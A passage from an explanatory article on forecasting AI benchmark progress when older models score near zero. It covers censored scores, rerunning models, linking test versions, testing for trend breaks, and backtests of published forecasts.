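The record should give a reason for every gap: the task did not exist, the model lacked the interface, its score was at the floor, nobody ran the test, or the developer had withdrawn the model. For each earlier model, it should also include the number of successes and attempts, such as 0 of 100, or the entry "not run". A zero alone is not enough, because 0 of 8 is compatible with a much higher success rate than 0 of 2,000, and someone may have assigned the zero without running the test.

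Researchers often replace zeros with a small number. *The Price of Intelligence* raises scores of zero to 0.1% before converting them to log-odds. With hundreds of models on many benchmarks, a few such replacements may do little harm. In the six-model example, they would put both early models at −6.9 and raise the fitted slope from 1.05 to 1.44. They would also create a jump of 3.4 units just before the 3% score, more than three times the usual quarterly step.

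The record should also include the version of the test, which can change without notice. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) examines the composite index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. The index has had three named versions since 2024, and the company has re-based it under an unchanged name at least five more times. When the paper compared the same models' scores before and after a re-base, the median ratio was between 0.56 and 0.88. The paper identifies a new version of a benchmark by a rule that would work on any leaderboard: between two successive copies of the results, more than half of the shared models changed score and the median change was at least one percentage point.

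### Measuring below the old floor

The next step is to run the older models again under the same conditions as the newer ones. Anthropic did this for the visual reasoning tests in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. It added a set of image-analysis tools and replaced the model that graded the answers, because the old grader sometimes failed to format its grades properly, which lowered the scores. It then re-evaluated all its earlier models with the new tools and grader.

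| Test | Tools | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures from biology papers | No | 58.5% | 79.7% | 1.0 |
| | Yes | 75.1% | 89.0% | 1.0 |
| Finding items on a screen | No | 57.7% | 79.5% | 1.0 |
| | Yes | 83.1% | 92.8% | 1.0 |
| Charts from scientific papers | No | 61.5% | 86.1% | 1.4 |
| | Yes | 78.9% | 93.2% | 1.3 |

In percentage points, the tools shrink the gap between the models by between a third and just over a half. In log-odds they hardly change it, so a forecaster would get about the same rate of progress with or without tools, as long as both models are tested the same way. On the screen test, comparing Opus 4.6 without tools to Mythos Preview with tools gives a gap of 2.2 log-odds units, more than twice the gap under matched conditions. But these two models came out only a few months apart, and SWE-agent helped GPT-4 Turbo far more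 than Claude 3 Opus, so a forecaster should not assume that new tools help every model equally.

Rerunning only some models can move the start of a series. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026 and re-evaluated key models, whose scores rose significantly. The default graph now shows only results from the new version. This prevents a false jump between versions, but it also removes every model that Epoch AI did not rerun, which leaves the series left-truncated.

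If the old models still score zero, the forecaster needs easier tasks. In the example, if the line is right, the two early models should score about 7% and 18% on tasks that are three log-odds units easier. With 100 attempts each, the difference between them would be about 2.2 standard errors, enough to suggest a trend. The models that scored 3% and 8% on the original tasks should score about 38% and 64% on the easier ones. If they don't, the two sets probably measure different skills, or the easier set is not as easy as the forecaster thought.

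It is best to write the easy tasks before seeing any old model's answers, as METR did with SWAA, and to cover a wide range of difficulty. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested methods that estimate a model's score on a full benchmark from a tenth of the questions. When the methods were trained on weaker models and used to predict the scores of the strongest 30%, all but one did worse than picking questions at random. Questions chosen for one range of ability can therefore give poor estimates in another.

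When easier tasks would test a different skill, more attempts at the original tasks can lower the detection limit, as PassUntil does. If the line in the example is right, the two early models should succeed about 21 and 7 times in 2,000 independent attempts. Both models would still have a 24% chance of scoring zero in 100 attempts each, so that result is consistent with the line. If neither model succeeded in 2,000 attempts, that would refute the line and be evidence of a real onset.

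But repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. In a March 2026 analysis of time horizons, METR allowed for this with a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own success rate, drawn from a distribution around the predicted rate. METR set the correlation between attempts at the same task to 0.1. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours imply a much higher correlation, about 0.67 if GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the tasks where its results were mixed.

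| Attempts by each early model | Chance of two zeros if the line is right |
|---|---|
| 100 tasks, once each | 24% |
| 2,000 tasks, once each | 1 in 3 trillion |
| 100 tasks, 20 times each, correlation 0.1 | 1 in 6 million |
| 100 tasks, 20 times each, correlation 0.67 | 3% |
| 100 tasks, 20 times each, correlation 1 | 24% |

New tasks are therefore more useful than repeated attempts. Even new tasks may overlap, because benchmark writers often produce many variants of one idea. METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

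Another way to measure progress below the floor is to score something other than the final answer. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) looked for a substitute measure for each of ten tasks and chose a form of top-$k$ accuracy for nine of them. Top-$k$ accuracy gives credit when the right token is among the model's $k$ most probable tokens, with $k$ between 1 and 5 in this case, so it can register progress before the right token becomes the most probable one. It requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often do not provide.

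### Linking versions of a test

When the tasks have changed, the forecaster needs anchors, which are models or tasks that appear in both versions. Costa's comparison of METR's two suites shows why joining the two series without adjustment is unsafe. Costa recommends choosing anchors from several model families and across the whole range of old scores, and allowing for error in both versions' scores.

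Anchors near the floor are of little use. If three models score 0, 0 and 1% on a new test, almost any difficulty above a certain level would fit those scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that its method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most of their scores come from the flat part of the S-curve. Good anchors are models that score well away from the floor and ceiling on both tests.

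An anchor must also stay the same. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* counts each update as a separate model because its method for linking versions assumes that a model's capability never changes. It links the versions with an item response model of 40 items, each with scores for at least 15 models.

### Fitting a line and testing for a break

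A suitable scale is one on which steady progress should be straight, usually log-odds for success rates and a logarithm for time horizons. For horizons with a known detection limit, the Tobit likelihood can then include the censored values. For success counts, the forecaster can use the counts directly. If model $i$, released at time $t_i$, succeeds $s_i$ times in $n_i$ independent attempts, the likelihood is proportional to

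$$\prod_i p_i^{\,s_i}(1-p_i)^{\,n_i-s_i}, \qquad p_i = \sigma(a + b\,t_i)$$

A model with no successes in $n_i$ attempts contributes a factor of $(1-p_i)^{n_i}$ to the likelihood, which omits any model that nobody ran. On a multiple-choice test, $p_i$ also needs a floor to account for guessing.

Suppose each of the six models in the example made 100 independent attempts. Fitting all six scores gives a slope of 1.15 (standard error 0.14), compared with 1.06 (standard error 0.16) from the four positive scores alone. The zeros make the line slightly steeper because the original line predicts one or two successes for the two early models together, and there were none. The forecast for the next quarter is 70%.

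Many published forecasts fit an S-curve directly to the percentages by least squares. This also avoids replacing zeros, since the curve is close to zero for weak models. But it treats a score of 0 out of 8 the same as 0 out of 2,000.

The forecaster should then compare the single line with a model that includes a real onset. In the example, the ability would be absent until the quarter of the 3% score and follow the line from then on. If each early model scored 0 of 100, the data are only about three times as probable under the onset model as under the single line, which is weak support for an extra assumption. If each scored 0 of 2,000 independent attempts, the best single line has a slope of about 1.55 and fits the later scores badly, so the data are several thousand times as probable under the onset model. Each early model's success rate would then be at most 0.15%, and the step to 3%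 would be at least 3 log-odds units.

Even that would not prove that the underlying skill appeared suddenly. If all 2,000 failures came from an inability to write commands in the required format, the onset would be of the ability to use the interface. The simplest way to find out is to read a sample of the failed attempts.

Testing for a lasting change in slope needs more data than the example has. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applied its method to real models, it found a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. But in simulations, the method's false alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. A forecaster can estimate the false alarm rate of their own test by simulating a steady trend with the real release dates, numbers of attempts and floor, and counting how often the test finds a break.

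Anthropic ran several other checks on Mythos Preview with its internal capability index. It placed the break at each of three earlier models in turn, and progress after the break was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before. It also removed groups of benchmarks and refitted the index as of each past release date, using only the data available then. The refits tested whether the newest model always looks like a break from the trend when it is new. Anthropic concluded that its trend had bent upwards, but the wide range of estimates leaves the size of the change very uncertain.

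### Widening the interval

In the example, chance variation alone, with 100 attempts, gives a 95% interval of 57% to 81% for the next quarter. Real models also scatter around their trend. If that scatter has a standard deviation of half a log-odds unit, the interval widens to at least 43% to 88%.

METR calculates its intervals for time horizons with a bootstrap, refitting the curve many times to random resamples of the data. Because tasks in the same family are related, it resamples families first, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. The intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction. METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, but lists other sources that the intervals don't account for.

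The shape of the fitted curve is one source of uncertainty in the horizon estimates. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance was strictly better, because failures on short tasks no longer flattened the curve. Errors in the human completion times also add uncertainty. Correcting for them might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

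A few tasks can also change a forecast substantially. Using only METR's private tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to about 7. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of public research tasks, which Anthropic told METR it had not trained on. At a doubling time of 131 days, that change moves the date at which a trend reaches a given horizon by about three months. Considering a second possible doubling time usually moves the date much further.

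### The limits of rerunning old models

Testing an old model in a new scaffold shows what the model could have done, which may be far more than anyone could get from it at the time. On ARC-AGI, for example, GPT-4o scored 5% when asked directly and about 40% with Ryan Greenblatt's scaffold. A forecast of when companies will start to use a capability should use the lower series, in which each model is tested with the tools of its time. The higher series is the one to use when the concern is that users could unlock dangerous abilities in a model after its release. A chart can show either trend but should not switch between them.

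Forecasters cannot rerun a model that its developer has withdrawn. They can use a close substitute, as METR did for GPT-3, or look for old results on another test that shares anchors with the new one. If neither is available, the correct entry is "not run". A weaker model's success or a stronger model's failure can still suggest a bound on the missing score, as long as it is clear which model is stronger.

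Training on the tasks is a harder problem because it affects old and new models differently. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. The tasks come from public software projects, so older models may have seen some of them, but later models have had more opportunities. If a model has memorised a fraction $m$ of the tasks and would solve a fraction $s$ of the rest, its score is $m + (1-m)s$. If the 42% model in the example had memorised a tenth of the tasks, it would solve only about 36% of the others. The last quarterly step would then be 0.8 log-odds units instead of 1.06, and the apparently steady progress would be a slowdown.

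One way to check for memorisation is to rewrite the questions. Anthropic altered 100 questions from a chart-reading test so that the answers changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. Mythos Preview and two competitors all scored higher on the altered version, so memorisation probably contributed little. Anthropic left out another visual test, MMMU-Pro, because many of its images were in the training data and few of its questions could be rewritten this way. For BrowseComp, which tests whether models can find obscure facts online, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview without tools or extended reasoning. The model still got 24% right. This fell to 15.1% when Anthropic counted only short answers, and Anthropic considers the lower figure the better upper bound on memorisation.

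### How well have benchmark forecasts done?

Backtesting means making a forecast from the data available at some past date and comparing it with what happened next. In backtests so far, forecasts have done best when they predict averages over many tasks and when they begin after scores have risen above the floor.

In 2024, David Owen studied how well training compute predicts BIG-Bench scores. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that compute predicted overall performance on the benchmark but not performance on individual tasks. Owen also noted that forecasting is especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the S-curve, which is where a late-starting series begins. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* later used the kind of curve Owen used to extrapolate one model's HellaSwag score during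 training. The curve overshot, with a typical error of 11 percentage points.

Results on other tests can help with this problem. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, took 77 models' scores on common benchmarks and reduced them to three capability measures $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$, which together explained about 97% of the variation. They then modelled the log-odds of success on a new task as

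$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3$$

Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to the results of weaker models and used them to predict the results of stronger ones. On four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, the predictions were accurate even when the weaker models scored only slightly above chance. Predictions from training compute were much less accurate, probably because developers differ in how much capability they get from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1-405B, and the predictions were still accurate.

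This is good evidence that results on easier tests help predict results on a harder test where weak models score close to the floor. But the method predicts a model's score from its results on other tests, so it does not show when a model with those results will arrive. It also needs some scores above the floor on the new task to estimate the weights.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about predictions from pretraining loss. It re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores were noisy, showed no trend, went down, changed direction or rose abruptly. Small changes to the set-up could also change the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose smoothly in one study but changed direction in another that used fewer answer options.

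One of Lourie and colleagues' cases looks much like a late start. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a study whose models covered a narrow range of loss. The trend was clearer in another study with a wider range. They relied on two existing studies, and the models whose sizes they list had at most a billion parameters, so the 39% may not apply to frontier models. Even so, the result means a forecaster should check that a task improves predictably before extending its trend, and should not assume that a method that worked on one benchmark will work on the next.

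Pimpale and colleagues made dated forecasts, which can be compared with later results. They first backtested six methods on 38 models. The best method used release date to predict a weighted average of benchmark scores, then used that average to predict the target benchmark, with a typical error of 8.2 percentage points. Using Elo rating as the intermediate step gave an error of 9.5 points, and predicting the benchmark directly from release date gave 12.5. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the backtests are weak evidence of how accurate longer forecasts would be.

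They then used the Elo method to forecast performance on three tests of AI agents in February 2025, with separate forecasts for a simple scaffold and for the best available scaffolds.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified in January 2026, best scaffolds | 87% | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified in January 2026, simple scaffold | 54% | GPT-5 Mini, from August 2025, scored 59.9% |
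| SWE-bench Verified reaches 90%, best scaffolds | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) | 93.9% in April 2026 |
| Cybench reaches 90%, best scaffolds | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) | 100% by April 2026 |

The 80.9% is Claude Opus 4.5's score, which ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* calls the best at its release. OpenAI still cited it as the record in February 2026. Mythos Preview produced both April results. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 Mini's score comes from a leaderboard where models have only a command line. GPT-5 Mini is also one of OpenAI's smaller models, so the simple-scaffold forecast was clearly too low.

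The forecast for the best scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified did well, though it was 6 points too high in January and about a month early on the date. But agents had already reached 62.2% when Pimpale and colleagues made it, so it did not test whether a forecaster can extrapolate from near the floor. Mythos Preview's 93.9% is also hard to interpret. OpenAI audited about 28% of the problems, mostly ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59% of those had tests that reject some correct solutions. These faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so Mythos Preview must have passed many of them, whether by chance, by skill or because it had seen them.

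Progress on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, was faster than forecast. A model passed 90% at least eight months before the predicted date, at the edge of the 95% interval, although Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 challenges. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for reasoning models and might be too conservative. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extrapolated its index from September 2024, and its forecast also fell short of the following year's best models, but only slightly.

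For RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Pimpale and colleagues had results from only eight models. They forecast that AI would match human experts in December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval that wide is appropriate for so little data, but almost any outcome would be consistent with it.

### An untested correction

No published study appears to have tested a censoring correction on AI benchmark data against later results. The evidence that it works comes from statistical theory and from fields such as water chemistry. Many forecasters avoid the issue by using only scores well above the floor. The correction may change the forecast little for an established benchmark, but it should matter most in a benchmark's first year, when there are few positive scores and many zeros.

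Researchers could test these methods on existing models by taking a benchmark with a long record, hiding every score after the first few positive ones, and forecasting the hidden scores in three ways: replacing zeros with a small number, deleting zeros, and fitting a likelihood that uses the counts. They could then compare the errors and check how often each method's intervals contained the true score. Where evaluators have run old models on easier tasks, as METR has, researchers could also use those results to check each method's estimate of the early trend that the zeros obscure.

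Checking a method's intervals would take many benchmarks, because each gives only one or two independent outcomes. Suppose a method's 95% intervals contain the result only 80% of the time. Over 20 independent forecasts, it would have four or more misses about 59% of the time, while a method with accurate intervals would do so less than 2% of the time. So even 20 benchmarks would often fail to expose the overconfident method, and real benchmarks are even less informative because they share models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes the same shortage of outcomes in forecasts of advanced AI generally, where few predictions have yet come due, and recommends that institutions independent of the AI companies compare forecasts with outcomes as the evidence accumulates.
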